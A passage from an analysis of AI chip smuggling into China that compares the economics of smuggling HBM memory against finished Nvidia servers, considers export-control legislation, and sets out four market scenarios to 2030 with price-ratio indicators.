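Smugglers may also switch from finished chips to HBM. It is Huawei's scarcest part, so a small smuggled amount lets Huawei finish a whole chip. Each 950DT has 96 gigabytes of memory but takes about 120 gigabytes to make, because some is lost in packaging. That memory would cost $1,800 at $15 a gigabyte, or $7,200 at four times that price. The smuggled memory would then cost $3,500 to $14,000 per H100e of finished chips. By comparison, a B300 at $60,000 to $80,000 costs $26,000 to $35,000 per H100e, and one at November's price costs about $174,000.

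The comparison leaves out the cost of the logic dies and packaging, but even a complete 950DT at $32,000 costs only about $63,000 per H100e. HBM is also smaller than a server and cannot transmit its location over a network, so stricter checks on Nvidia's servers could push smugglers towards it. But they would have trouble finding sellers, because only a few companies make HBM, while Nvidia's chips pass through many distributors and data centres.

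Smuggled memory should become less useful towards 2028 if CXMT expands as Epoch AI expects and the speed of Huawei's chips becomes a tighter limit. Chinese factories would then gain more from better chipmaking tools. A lithography machine is hard to smuggle because it weighs many tonnes and needs specialists to install it. Spare parts are easier to move and would become more valuable if the MATCH Act restricted servicing. The bill would also ban some purchases that Chinese factories can now legally make from Dutch and Japanese suppliers, so recorded smuggling could rise even if no more equipment reached China.

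### Four scenarios to 2030

The ratio of Chinese to American prices for Nvidia's newest servers is the quickest sign of which way the market is moving. The price bands in the table are rough and come from the break-even calculations.

| Scenario | Conditions | Chinese price ÷ US price | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage continues | Demand grows about 2.5-fold a year, and both governments keep imports tight | Above 3 | Waits of a year for Ascends; high prices for A100s |
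| Market splits | CXMT expands as forecast, and demand grows by 50% to 80% a year | 1.5–3 for the newest chips, about 1 for older ones | Ascends available within weeks; leading labs still train on Nvidia chips |
| Legal imports return | Beijing releases H200s, or Washington allows Blackwell sales | Below 1.5 | Nvidia reports Chinese data-centre revenue again |
| Chinese chips suffice | Huawei makes about 9 million H100e in 2030, and demand grows by no more than 60% a year | About 1 or lower | Labs choose Ascends for training; Huawei exports them freely |

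A continued shortage looks most likely until at least 2028, when Chinese chips would meet only about a third of new demand at that growth rate. Smuggling would remain very profitable, but if enforcement kept most chips out, volumes could be small even with high prices.

A split market is the most plausible outcome. Chinese chips would first replace smuggled ones for serving models, where the Ascends' bandwidth makes them competitive. Demand for smuggled H100s and A100s should then collapse before demand for Nvidia's newest chips does. The total number of smuggled chips could fall sharply while a few labs still obtained enough of them for important training runs.

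Legal imports could return much sooner, because they require only decisions by Beijing and Washington. 方 reports that President Trump has said he might allow sales of Blackwell chips in two to three years, once Nvidia has a newer generation. Beijing would also have to let them in. Its treatment of the H200 suggests that it might admit only enough to relieve the worst shortages. Resale prices would then fall but stay above American levels.

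Self-sufficiency by 2030 is the least likely of the four. The 9 million H100e in the table depends on SMIC reaching a target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month and on memory no longer limiting production. The 60% growth rate is applied to the 1.35 million H100e a year that China was adding in 2026, a figure that understates demand. Even with enough chips in total, some labs would keep paying for smuggled Nvidia hardware if it let them finish a training run months earlier.

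Resale prices can fall because fewer people want smuggled chips or because smugglers are bringing in more of them. Ascend prices and waiting times help show which. If B300 prices fall while Ascends become cheaper and easier to get, domestic supply is probably catching up. If they fall while customers still wait a year for Ascends and no legal imports have arrived, smuggling has probably increased. Rents inside China are a useful third measure because customers actually pay them, whereas a resale quote, such as $3 million for a server, may come from a trader who has none to sell.
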